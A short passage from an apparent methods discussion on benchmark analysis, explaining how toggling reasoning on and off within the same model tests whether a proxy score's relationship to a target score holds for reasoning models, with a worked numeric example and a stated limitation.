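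Some models can run with reasoning switched on or off, which allows an easier comparison. If the ratio of the target's loading to the proxy's is 0.8 and switching reasoning on raises the proxy score by 10 points, the target score should rise by about 8 points. If it instead rises by an average of 20 points across a dozen models, the old relationship underestimates reasoning models' target scores. Comparing each model with itself removes most of the differences in knowledge and training data. But a model with reasoning switched off has still been trained to reason, so the comparison could miss changes caused by that training.
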